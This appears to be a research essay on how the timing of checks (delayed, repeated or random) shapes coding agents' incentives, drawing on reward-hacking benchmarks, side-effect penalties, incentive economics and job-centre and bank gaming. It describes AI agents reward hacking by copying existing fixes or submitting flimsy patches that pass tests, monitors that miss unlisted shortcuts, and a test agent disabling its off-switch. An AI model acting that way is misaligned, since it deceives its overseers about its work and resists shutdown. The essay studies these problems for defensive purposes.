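Contest solutions are short enough to read in full, and judges do worse on larger work. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models monitoring the agents caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on real software projects. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 invented coding sessions, about half of which contained a hack. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure (F1) that counts both missed hacks and false alarms. Training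 usually produces several attempts at each task anyway, so this comparison should be easy to add. Newer models may well be better judges, but the programs they check will also be longer.

### Watching how the agent works

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team kept ordinary tests as the basis of the reward and added two further checks. One is a task-quality judge, an agent that inspects each training task before use. It checks whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it, because some instructions are only a few words long or refer to a private chat, and some tests require a spelling mistake in the output. Removing the tasks it rejected improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

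The other check is a monitor that records the agent's commands, web requests and edits during training. It compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the pull request that originally fixed the bug, and a match lowers the reward. The Qwen Team had found that agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts. However, 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall, so without a penalty, training would probably have made retrieving solutions more common.

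Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed the tests and triggered the monitor (the "hacked resolved" rate) fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without triggering it (the "clean resolved" rate) rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total share of passing attempts therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so a team that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

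The same monitor shaped the training and decided which solutions counted as clean, so a model that had learned some unlisted shortcut would also look clean. The two runs differed only in the monitor, so the improvement can't be credited to the task-quality judge.

The improvement also concerns honesty more than durability. The monitor penalises an agent for copying the maintainers' own fix, however durable, but not for inventing a flimsy patch. The Qwen Team acknowledges that valid bug fixes range from repairs of the underlying cause to workarounds that suppress the symptoms, and that a pass-or-fail reward treats them alike. Even with both additions, the flimsy patch therefore still earns the same reward as the durable repair.

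### Why a fixed check wears out

The Qwen Team goes further and argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, partly because people can't state everything they want in advance. People often notice a missing requirement only when they see work that violates it, so every check leaves something out.

Training reinforces any attempt that earns reward through a gap in the check. A stronger agent can find gaps that a weaker one never reached, so a review at the start of training can't list them all. A check that was hard for a weak model may also become so easy for a stronger one that it no longer distinguishes good work from excellent work.

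The experiments fit this account. In the run without a monitor, the agent kept passing tests at a high rate late in training while its clean rate dropped sharply. In a separate experiment on web pages, the model learned to write longer and longer code when judges scored the code and screenshots, which raised its score. This did not happen when the judge clicked through the running page.

An agent acting as the inspector can also make mistakes. For large programs built from scratch, the Qwen Team had an agent write a checklist from the specification and test the finished code against it. Early versions of the inspector often read the code without running it. Some fixed the program's bugs before grading it, or explained away a failed test. After several rounds of better instructions, the inspector picked the best of up to four programs about 67% of the time, as measured by the original project's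 tests. A fifth round, which added still more detailed rules, made the inspector worse.

The Qwen Team addresses this by updating the check throughout training. After each stretch, a reviewing agent reads a sample of sessions, and any new recurring shortcut goes on the monitor's list. The published comparison is between this updated monitor and no monitor, so it doesn't show how quickly one that was never updated would have failed. The claim about every fixed reward therefore rests mainly on the general argument, which is plausible but not proved.

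Updating the list works here because the shortcuts are visible in the session record. A patch that fails after two weeks may leave no sign there, so somebody would have to see it fail before they knew what to add. Even a check done entirely at the deadline may therefore depend on people following up on earlier work, although what they find need not change any agent's grade.

### Paying for future possibilities

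*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a bonus for what somebody could still do afterwards, whereas the checks so far have graded the work as it stands. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it loses part of its bonus because nobody can later put flowers in that vase, even though its designers never mentioned vases.

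When a task ends in state s, the bonus is

bonus = β · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. V_i(s) measures how easy task i would be from state s:

V_i(s) = expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps that the best possible agent would need, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The longer the task would take, the less it adds, and an impossible task adds nothing.

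This bonus could detect the nine pasted copies in the expense program. Suppose the next request is for German dates, γ is 0.9, and each place that needs editing counts as one step. A program with one shared date reader would score 0.9, while the program with nine copies would score 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

It would help less with the hard-coded 2026. V_i(s) assumes that the best possible agent starts immediately, and that agent would replace the constant in one step, so the constant lowers the bonus only slightly. But the firm's real problem is that nobody knows the constant is there until January.

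The bonus also gives an agent a reason to interfere with events around it. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Eaten sushi is useless for future tasks, so an agent pursuing the bonus took the dish off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the final state s with s′, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In a predictable world, each task then contributes the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′) to the bonus. The sushi would have been eaten if the agent had done nothing, so saving it does not increase the bonus.

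This cap also removes the reward for making future work easier than it was before. The expense program already read dates in nine places when the agent received it, so adding German dates would have scored 0.39 if the agent had done nothing. With the cap, the shared reader and the nine copies both score 0.39. The uncapped version may be better for code that nobody else is changing.

The method worked in the researchers' small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could save time by pushing it into a corner, where it would stay stuck. With the bonus, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box movable. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state failed because neither push could be fully undone, so the agent lost that bonus either way.

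Scaling this up is hard. On the largest puzzle, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A learned approximation still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without the bonus. The researchers also treated every possible state as an equally likely goal, which makes little sense for software, where most possible states are gibberish. Somebody would have to supply realistic future requests and have an agent attempt them, so each grade would take much more work.

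### Simulating a future in which the agent stops

A grader could also ask what happens if the agent leaves everything alone from now on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for actions that change its ability to pursue other goals, even goals that the researchers generated at random. For an action a in state s, the basic penalty is

penalty = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

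where ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Q_i is the most reward that the agent could expect to collect for goal i after that choice.

A single-step comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only other goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can expect about 250 points under the discount rate that Turner and colleagues used. If it does nothing now, it can expect about 249, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1 point.

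Turner and colleagues solve this with what later work calls inaction rollouts. They compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The agent ends up running in the first and shut down in the second, so the penalty is now much larger. In their tests, the version without these simulations disabled the switch.

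The same comparison with inaction would miss a patch that holds for only a week. The web service would have crashed without the patch too, so after two simulated weeks the two futures look the same and the agent gets no penalty. Comparing with inaction detects harm that the agent adds. To detect a benefit that doesn't last, the grader has to compare the simulated future with what the firm asked for, a service that stays up. Training with simulated hindsight, where an evaluator sees a simulated outcome before judging an answer, comes closer to this.

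Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which the simulations miss even added harm. An agent has to go from a house to a shop, and it must open the door to leave. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

When the agent considers opening the door, the simulation correctly predicts a broken vase if the agent then does nothing more, so the agent receives a penalty for opening it. But it has to open the door to do its job, so it receives that penalty whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, the comparison starts again from the open door. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase anyway, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

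Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing with a future in which the agent never acted at all. In that future the door stays shut and the vase survives, so the agent gains by closing the door. Turner and colleagues had rejected this comparison because an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have been destroyed if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the task reward should rule this out, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment that the vase is intact. That seems right, but it gives part of the work back to the designer, who must again specify which results should last.

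Both methods also depend on predicting the future correctly. The agents that ran these simulations had perfect models of tiny worlds, but they looked only as far as the ninth step, so they would have missed a vase that fell on the tenth.

### What an inspection at the deadline can't see

Some later failures come from changes nobody could have known about. Most programs use packages that other people maintain, and *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) points out that a change in one of these packages can alter a program even when its own code stays the same. The standard defence is to fix the exact version of each package, and an inspector could check at the deadline that this has been done.

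But a fixed version can also cause problems. *Taming the Drift* (2026) describes a failure in the open-source project httpx, whose build instructions named version 1.21.4 of the Go programming language. The developers later raised the project's minimum to version 1.23.0, and the build failed even though the instructions hadn't changed. An inspector who approved those instructions before the change would have been right to do so.

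The tests that passed at the deadline may not detect such a change when it arrives. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hejderup and Gousios planted many faults in packages used by Java projects and found substantial gaps in what the projects' tests caught.

Other failures are present from the start but develop slowly. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, had AI tools write 12 small web services, all of which passed their functional tests. When they sent each service a steady stream of requests for 48 hours, memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12. The fastest rise was about 4.4 megabytes an hour, which would take roughly five months to fill the test machine's 16 gigabytes, so no ordinary test would run long enough to reach the crash.

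The researchers measured the memory use of the whole machine, so a rise doesn't prove that the service was leaking. Services written by people showed similar trends. A careful reader could also have found some likely causes on the first day. One service that turns pictures into an animation deletes the uploaded files only if the conversion succeeds, so every failed conversion leaves files behind. A reviewer at the deadline can therefore catch some slow failures by reading the code, or by measuring a trend and extending it, but will miss those that develop only under conditions the test doesn't reproduce.

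The evaluator could in principle see the remaining flaws but doesn't recognise them. The complexity measures that Patel and colleagues tried could not pick out the code that caused trouble later, and neither could most of the signals that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared at the merge. A stricter grader that relied on such signals would mostly mark down the wrong work.

A later check helps with some of these flaws, because consequences are often easier to recognise than causes. Anyone can see that a service is down, even if only an expert could have seen that the patch treated just the symptom of a crash. Other flaws never become obvious. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that agents made to speed up software, and found that for most of the merged changes, the accompanying tests also pass on the old, slow code. If such a change made nothing faster, the program would keep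 working as before, so a later check would expose the failure only if somebody timed the program, which they could have done at the deadline.

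## What do incentive models predict for delayed, repeated and random checks?

A later check changes an agent's incentives only if some of its reward depends on the result. Economists have studied this problem with managers, firms and students. Withholding a reward until later can make durable work the better choice, but the delay has to be long enough for the alternative that takes the least effort to fail. An agent has no incentive to make its work last beyond the last check it knows about. If checks are unpredictable, the agent can't tell when a failure would go unnoticed, though such checks work better against some faults than others.

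### How long the reward must wait

In the web service example, passing the check earned 20 points, while the durable repair took 10 points of effort and the patch 4. If the durable repair never fails and the patch fails at a rate of 5% a day, the chance that the patch still works on day D is e^(−0.05D).

If the firm withholds the whole reward until a check on day D, the agent expects to net 20e^(−0.05D) − 4 from the patch and 10 from the repair. The repair becomes the better choice after 7.1 days, when the patch's chance of surviving falls below 0.7. An imperfect test at the deadline had the same threshold, so waiting about a week deters this patch as well as an immediate test that catches it 30% of the time.

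A larger reward shortens the delay needed to make the patch the worse choice. At 200 points, the patch is the better choice only if its chance of surviving is above 0.97, so a delay of about 15 hours is enough.

The firm might prefer to pay half at hand-in and half on day 8. The patch then earns 10 points for certain and another 6.7 on average, which leaves 12.7 after effort, compared with 10 for the repair. If the firm had withheld everything until day 8, the repair would have won by 10 to 9.4. In general, if the firm withholds a share w of the reward, the repair wins when

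w · (1 − e^(−0.05D)) > 0.3

The left side is the expected share of the reward lost by patching. The right side is the effort that patching saves, 6 points out of 20. With half the reward withheld, the delay has to exceed 18.3 days to deter patching. With 30% or less withheld, no delay is long enough. Similarly, the managers in Stein's model borrow less from next year's earnings when they keep more of their shares.

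An agent usually has more than two options, though. A third could be a more careful patch that takes 5 points of effort and fails at a rate of 1% a day. The table gives the agent's expected net points when the firm withholds the whole reward until the check.

| Day of the check | Durable repair | Patch failing at 5% a day | Patch failing at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| 8 | 10 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
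| 20 | 10 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.8 |

A check on day 8 makes the quick patch a bad choice for the agent, but the agent switches to the careful patch, which remains a better choice than the repair for any check before day 28.8. A firm that counted failures in the first week would see them drop from about 30% of services to 7%. It might conclude that the agent had started to make durable repairs, even though 97% of the services would still break within a year.

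These predictions assume that the later check can detect the failure. If a grader reran the same six tests on the expense program a month later, the list of stored answers would pass again. Delaying the check doesn't lower the value of such work unless the later check uses new information, such as a record of the errors employees ran into.

### Keeping pay at risk after the work ends

*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) works out how a firm should pay a chief executive who can raise current returns in ways that reduce later ones, for example by scrapping a profitable investment. The executive retires after period L. Each way of inflating returns has a release lag, which is the number of periods before the damage appears, and M is the longest possible lag.

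If the executive can't inflate returns, pay after retirement under the best contract doesn't depend on the firm's later performance, which the executive can no longer affect. If the executive can inflate returns, pay has to depend on the firm's returns until period L + M, and the executive can't withdraw the last of the money before then.

In one example, the executive works for three periods and is paid in five, and the longest lag is one period. Pay in the last two periods depends on the return in the fourth period, after the executive has left. The strength of this link is proportional to q, the immediate gain in returns for each unit of later loss. If q is zero, the executive gains nothing by inflating returns, and the link disappears.

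A temporary fix shows the release lag most clearly. Suppose the agent can, with 4 points of effort, renew an expired access key and keep the web service running for exactly ten days. The fix nets 16 points if the check comes within ten days and −4 if it comes later, so the firm has to withhold the reward for just over ten days. To set that delay, the firm has to know the longest lag. For the hard-coded 2026 in the expense program, the lag could be most of a year.

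Edmans and colleagues prefer gradual release of pay to clawbacks, which recover money the firm has already paid. The board must explicitly decide to claw back pay, whereas gradual release happens automatically once the contract is in place. The argument seems stronger for AI training, because once a training algorithm has used a reward to adjust a model, nobody can simply take the reward back.

Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, reach the less strict conclusion that the most profitable contract tolerates some manipulation. In their model, too, a firm could defer pay long enough to stop all manipulation. But this would tie a retired executive's wealth to the firm's fortunes when the firm no longer needs to encourage effort, and the firm would have to pay extra for that risk. The most profitable contract also relies more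 on deferring pay while the executive is still in office than on deferring it past retirement.

Bad luck can weaken a delayed check even when the agent maximises its expected reward and so doesn't demand extra reward for taking risks. Suppose outside events, such as a change in another company's software, break the web service at a rate of 1% a day whichever repair the agent made, and the grader can't tell what caused a failure. An agent choosing between the durable repair, the quick patch and doing nothing then picks the durable repair only if the check comes between about day 8 and day 69. If the check comes later, the expected reward from either fix is less than the effort it takes, so the agent does best to leave the service alone.

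Against the careful patch, the durable repair never wins. If x is the chance that no outside event has broken the service by the day of the check, the repair nets 20x − 10. The careful patch fails at the same 1% rate by itself, so it nets 20x² − 5. Its lead is

5 − 20x(1 − x)

and since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the lead is never negative. The best that the firm can achieve is a tie on day 69, when both options net nothing. Discounting the delayed reward by 1% a day would have the same effect as these accidents.

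A long delay therefore works only if the grader can separate the agent's failures from everybody else's. Pan and colleagues did this in SWE-Maintain by first confirming that the developers' own patches kept passing the same tests.

### The last check in a series

Repeated checks can be weaker than a single delayed check. Suppose the firm pays 5 points at each of four checks, at hand-in and on days 10, 20 and 30. The careful patch then nets 12.3 points on average, more than the durable repair. With a single check on day 30, the patch nets 9.8, less than the repair. Splitting the reward helps the patch because the earlier payments are less at risk than the last one.

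The earlier checks also reveal nothing that the last one would miss, because in this example a service that breaks stays broken. They become useful when the agent can touch up its work before a check. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) calls this window dressing. A firm that knows the inspection date has a strong incentive to work shortly before it and a weak one just afterwards. Similarly, an agent maintaining a web service could leave it down for most of the month and restart it on day 30. Checks on days 10 and 20 would make that take more work.

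Work that lasts past the final check earns the full reward, however many checks there are. If a temporary fix lasts 31 days and takes 6 points of effort, it nets 14 points under the four checks above, 4 more than the durable repair. Adding checks on days 5, 15 and 25 doesn't change this. The fix would fail an added check on day 40, but a fix that lasts 41 days would then have the same advantage.

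After the check on day 20, an agent that keeps working on the service faces the original deadline problem, with 5 points at stake instead of 20. Only one check remains, the agent knows its date, and nothing that happens after that check affects the reward.

In Marinovic and Varas's model, a contract with constant incentives leads the executive to manipulate too much, particularly in the final years, because more of the damage then appears after the executive has left. Even under the best contract, manipulation increases towards the end of the executive's time in office.

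Earlier checks can still work even if the agent plans to abandon the service after the last one, because the 5 points for passing on day 10 don't depend on what the agent will do on day 30. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players cooperate because they expect cooperation in later rounds, so a known final round can remove the reason to cooperate in any round.

An intermediate check can also strengthen incentives when a worker's pay is capped. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models this case with an employer who observes the worker's total output once partway through a project and again at the end. If the cap is high, the employer does best to skip the midterm review and offer one large final payment. If it is low, even the largest possible final payment may not motivate the worker throughout the project.

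With a midterm review, an employer can motivate early work by changing what the worker must do later, as well as with money. A worker who did well in the first part faces a lower standard for the final prize, while one who did badly faces a higher standard or dismissal without pay. If the cap on pay is low enough, an exceptional result can earn the whole prize immediately, with no further work. Cetemen and colleagues prove that adding a midterm review can sustain full effort when the cap is slightly too low for a final payment alone to do so.

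A later review gives the employer more information about the worker's effort but leaves less future work with which to reward the worker, so the best date balances the two. A review very near the start is worse than none because it reveals almost nothing about effort.

Coding agents often have capped rewards too, typically 1 for passing. But a midterm review of this kind motivates an agent only if its reward from later work counts towards the same total. A chain of tasks like those in *Multi-step SWE* could meet this condition if training added up the rewards for all the steps, but an agent that hands in a single repair and stops has no later work to reward.

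An early check can also backfire. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, shows that making managers wait longer for their stock options can encourage short-termism if the firm may replace them in the meantime. A manager who would lose the options on dismissal has a strong reason to look good when the firm decides whether to replace them.

The same effect can occur in the web service example. Suppose the firm withholds the whole reward until day 8, but cancels it if the work fails a test at hand-in. The durable repair is a larger change than the quick patch, so it may be more likely to fail that test. A 4% chance of failure lowers its expected payoff to 9.2 points, just below the quick patch's 9.4.

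### Checks at unpredictable times

A known check on day 9 never catches a temporary fix that lasts exactly ten days, so the fix nets 16 points. Suppose the firm instead draws the time of the check from an exponential distribution with a mean of 9 days. The chance that the check comes in the next hour is then the same however long the agent has waited. The check comes within ten days with probability 1 − e^(−10/9), or 0.67, so the fix nets 9.4 points on average, slightly less than the durable repair.

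The margin is narrow, as a fix that lasted 11 days would net 10.1 points and again be the agent's better option. But the agent now gains from every extra day its work lasts. If both take 4 points of effort, a fix that lasts 9 days nets 8.6 points under the random check and one that lasts 90 days nets almost 16, whereas both earn the same reward under the known check.

Random checks are slightly worse than a fixed date at deterring a quick patch that fails at a constant rate. The patch nets 8.8 points with a check on day 9 and 9.8 with a random check that averages 9 days. Its chance of surviving falls fastest in the first few days, so an early check raises its expected score more than an equally late one lowers it. A fixed delay of 7.1 days is enough to deter the patch, while a random delay has to average 8.6 days.

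Check times drawn from an exponential distribution have no latest possible date, but a real evaluation has to end. If the agent knows that the check always comes within 30 days, a fix that lasts 31 days will pass. The agent also has no reason to maintain its work once it learns that the check has happened. The firm would therefore have to keep the check secret or leave open the possibility of another one.

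A grader can also randomise what it tests. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests to the policing of speeding drivers. Drivers who know where the police will be can slow down there and speed everywhere else. Keeping the positions secret gives drivers some reason to slow down everywhere, but the risk of being caught at any one place may be too small to deter them. Lazear concludes that whether to announce what will be tested depends on how hard learning is and how much monitoring costs. Students who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, which means telling them exactly what the test requires.

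Suppose ten kinds of event can bring down the web service, and the grader can simulate only one. Preparing for each event takes the agent 1 point of effort, and passing the test earns it 20 points. If the grader announces the event, the agent prepares for only that one and nets 19 points. If the grader picks the event at random, each preparation adds 2 points of expected reward, which is more than the effort it takes, so the agent prepares for all ten.

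If each preparation instead takes 3 points, perhaps because the agent is less capable, none is worth the effort under a random pick. An announced test would at least get the agent to prepare for one event. A secret test is therefore better only if the reward and the amount of testing are large enough to make general preparation worthwhile.

Varas and colleagues study how predictable the timing of inspections should be. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low, and effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections reveal the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. If the next inspection comes at time T, the firm has enough incentive to make full effort at an earlier time t when

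E[e^(−(r + λ)(T − t))] ≥ q

Here E is the average over possible inspection times, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit, λ is the rate at which the effects of past effort fade, and q rises with the cost of effort. A distant inspection gives the firm little incentive to put in effort today because the profit is far off and quality may have changed by then.

If r + λ is 5% a day and q is 0.7, scheduled inspections can be at most 7.1 days apart, while random inspections can average 8.6 days apart, so the regulator needs about a sixth fewer. With scheduled inspections, the incentive is just strong enough immediately after each one and stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. A constant risk of inspection keeps it just strong enough throughout. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant risk is the cheapest policy for a regulator that wants only to maintain effort.

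These two numbers are the longest gaps between inspections that still motivate the firm, whereas in the quick-patch example they were the shortest delays that would deter the patch. They differ because the effects of today's effort fade in the inspection model, so an inspection has to come soon, while poor work in the patch example takes time to show, so the check has to come late. Software can involve both processes, since a patch may take weeks to fail while other people's edits gradually replace the agent's code. A check then has to come after most bad patches have failed but before too much of the original work has been replaced.

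Even in the model by Varas and colleagues, random inspections aren't always best. A regulator may also want the results for its own decisions, such as steering children towards better schools. This favours regular reviews, because the regulator prefers to wait until its last result is out of date. When it wants both to motivate firms and to inform its decisions, the best policy can combine regular and random inspections. The regulator leaves recently inspected firms alone for a fixed period, inspects some of them when that period ends, and inspects the others at random times after that.

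The result also depends on what else the inspected party can do. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model a principal that wants an agent to comply with a rule and voluntarily disclose any breaches. In their model, predictable inspections maximize compliance, and the principal suspends them while the agent reports that it isn't complying. Cetemen and colleagues find that a random date can improve a midterm review. They also cite recent work in which the better choice between random and predictable timing depends on whether effort mainly produces breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns.

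### Which assumptions fit AI agents?

The examples above assume that effort lowers the agent's payoff, which isn't true of every training setup. If effort doesn't affect the payoff, the quick patch and the durable repair are worth the same when checked immediately, but any delay makes the repair worth more. After one day, the patch would be worth 19 points on average and the repair 20.

The inspection models also assume that the evaluator sticks to its policy. Varas and colleagues leave aside regulators that can't commit to one. Commitment should be easier in AI training, where a program can pick a random date and run the check without anyone's approval.

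Other assumptions fit trained agents less well. Edmans and colleagues, and Marinovic and Varas, model executives who dislike risk and can save privately, both of which affect how much the firm has to pay. An agent trained to maximise expected reward has no savings and needs no compensation for risk. Its developers also choose how heavily it discounts later rewards. Deferral mainly burdens the developers, who have to wait for each score.

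Varas and colleagues describe a firm that keeps working between inspections, but a coding agent often hands in its work and stops. A later check then can't get the agent to maintain the work and can only affect what it hands in. The models of window dressing and midterm reviews fit agents that run a service or develop a project over a long period.

An agent may have to learn new incentives from its rewards, whereas a manager can read a new contract and change course the same day. Learning can take many attempts if the delay before the check is only just long enough to favor the durable repair. With a check on day 8, the repair beats the quick patch by only 0.6 points on average. Each patch nets either 16 points or −4, so training would need about 250 attempts with the patch before the typical random error in its average fell to 0.6 points. With a check on day 30, the repair leads by 9.5 points,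 and a few attempts would usually be enough to show which is better.

Hiding the date of a check from an agent that learns from rewards doesn't make the check unpredictable in the sense these models require. If every check in training comes on day 9, fixes that last only nine days earn the full reward, so training reinforces them even if nobody has told the agent the date. Developers have to vary the date during training to get the effect of a random check.

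## Has moving or repeating the check worked in human institutions?

Researchers have measured how people responded when government agencies and bank regulators changed the timing of performance checks. In US job training, adding a later check at a known date seems to have moved the gaming to that date. The later check was also about as poor a guide to lasting gains as the earlier one. In UK banking, regulators began to count every day instead of only the last day of each month. Banks stopped temporarily shrinking their balance sheets for the report, but they also did less business with small clients.

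### Job centres that chose the day of the check

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) funded more than 620 local centres in the US that trained poor people and others who had trouble finding work. It aimed to raise their long-term earnings. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that the key measure in the early years was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left.

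Centres that beat their target received extra money. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) puts the average award in 1987 at 7% of a centre's budget. Centres had to spend at least 70% of any award on training but could spend the rest on staff pay. Courty and Marschke estimate that this could have raised salaries by up to 15%, though they found little evidence that centres paid out that much. Managers may also have wanted the awards for the bigger budget and professional recognition.

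The centres themselves decided when a trainee officially left. Under the program that preceded JTPA, some had kept people enrolled for two or three years after the last contact, which hid the failures. JTPA therefore required a centre to close a case after 90 days without training or other service.

That still left room for gaming. Suppose a trainee finishes a course on 1 March without a job. If she finds one on 10 April, the centre can close her case that day and record a success, even if she loses the job a week later. If she finds nothing, the centre can wait until the end of May before recording a failure. Courty and Marschke found that, on average, centres did this. If they had reported everyone's status on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower.

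At the end of the financial year, a centre just above its target tended to keep its unemployed trainees' cases open until the new year began, because closing them could have lost it the award. Centres far above or far below their targets closed such cases sooner, since the extra failures wouldn't change the result. Waiting might also have been good practice, since it gave staff time to help people find work, but that doesn't easily explain why centres just above their targets waited longer than the others.

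The centres that did this most also achieved the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think keeping track of dates took staff time away from training, although weak centres may have had more need to game. A later version of the research, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), concludes that the gaming harmed the program's true goal.

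### Thirteen weeks later

Between 1988 and 1992, the US Department of Labor gradually replaced the exit-day measures with follow-up measures, partly out of concern that the old ones favoured quick job placement over training with lasting effects. One new measure counted the trainees who had a job 13 weeks after leaving, and another averaged the number of weeks they had worked during that period.

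The change should have made the choice of exit day less valuable, because a centre could no longer be sure that a trainee would still have the job when employment was checked. Courty and Marschke didn't measure exit timing under the new rules, so they can't say how much of the old gaming disappeared, but they did ask centres what they had started doing instead.

In a telephone survey of managers at 13 centres in early 1994, 11 answered the question about contact with trainees after exit. Nine said that staff had begun to follow trainees until the end of the 13 weeks. One centre called people in week 10 and pressed those without work to find a job by week 13. Another called in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check whether the trainee was "ready for follow-up survey". Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some urged employers to keep the trainee on. The managers said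 that after the third month they offered no more counselling or help finding work and didn't contact the trainee again.

The later check probably got centres to provide some useful help that the exit-day check hadn't rewarded. A parent who gets childcare for three months may keep a job she would otherwise have lost in the second week, and the experience may help her find the next one. But a trainee's need for childcare doesn't end in week 13, so the cut-off suggests that the centres were working towards the date of the check.

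This evidence is thin because the managers answered from memory and the survey didn't record how many trainees lost their jobs in week 14. Weekly employment records would show whether job losses jumped just after the check. The survey supports the claim that effort moved to the new date, but without those records it can't be used to estimate how much harm this did.

Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random date within a fixed window, so that centres would have to spread their help across the window. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA in 2000, instead extended the follow-up from three months to six and added a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the program.

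That comparison also has a weakness. People often enrol just after their earnings have fallen, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were useless. Courty and Marschke see such revisions as trial and error, in which designers find out how people can game a measure only after introducing it.

### Did the later check measure lasting gains?

A trainee who would have found work anyway counts as a success on the exit day and again 13 weeks later. To learn what the training achieved, an evaluator has to know what would have happened without it.

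Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used a randomised trial at 16 JTPA centres to estimate this. The trial admitted some accepted applicants to the program and shut others out for 18 months. For any group of people, such as women who had finished high school, the gain from the program is

gain = average outcome of those admitted − average outcome of those shut out

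The researchers scaled up this difference because about four in ten of those admitted never took part. They calculated the gains in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months for 43 overlapping groups, and compared them with each group's results on the short-run measures. If those measures predicted the gains well, the groups with the best short-run results would have gained the most.

No short-run measure accounted for more than about an eighth of the variation in gains between groups (R² = 0.125), and many of the relationships were negative. For example, groups of women with higher hourly wages on the day they left the program gained less employment from it over the next 18 months. A centre that picked applicants likely to score well on these measures would therefore not have been picking those whom training helped most.

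The 13-week measures were not clearly better than the exit-day measures. Heckman and colleagues write that the share of variation explained nearly always fell when they replaced an exit-day measure with a 13-week one, but in their published results it fell in 10 of 16 comparisons and rose in the other six. In the most encouraging result, employment on the exit day explained 1% of the variation in men's earnings gains over 30 months, while employment at 13 weeks explained 8%.

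Some of this weakness may come from the data. The estimated gains for individual groups were very imprecise, especially over 30 months, and even a good short-run measure can't closely track a noisy estimate. The analysis also tests whether the measures favoured the right trainees, not whether a centre that improved its teaching would have scored better. Still, four of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review reached similar conclusions, and two had mixed results.

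The 13-week check repeated the earlier check at a later date, much like rerunning the same six tests on the expense program a month after delivery. It could show that a trainee had lost her job, but not whether the training had helped her get it.

### Banks that shrink for a day

Bank regulators have used both single-day checks and daily averages to measure a bank's leverage ratio, which is roughly its capital divided by its total assets. The international rules known as Basel III set a minimum of 3%. A bank with $3 billion of capital and $110 billion of assets has a ratio of 2.7%, but if it sheds $10 billion of assets for one night, its ratio that night is 3%.

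Banks can most easily shed the assets they finance through repos, short-term loans secured on bonds. Many repos last only one night and earn the bank little, so skipping a day costs it almost nothing.

In 2017, banks based in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported their ratio for the last day of the quarter, according to *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. US and UK banks reported most of its components as daily averages over the quarter. All of these banks traded in the US repo market, so the two rules could be compared.

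Anbil and Senyuz (2022), in *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships*, measured borrowing in one large part of that market between 2008 and 2016. After Basel III took effect, European dealers' borrowing fell by an average of 30% on the last day of the quarter. US dealers showed no significant change around that date.

Before Basel III, European dealers already cut their borrowing by about 11% on those days, so the new ratio seems to have strengthened an existing habit. In October 2014, soon after Basel III took effect, regulators also changed the European reporting rule from an average of three month-end figures to the quarter-end figure alone. This may have contributed to the larger dip.

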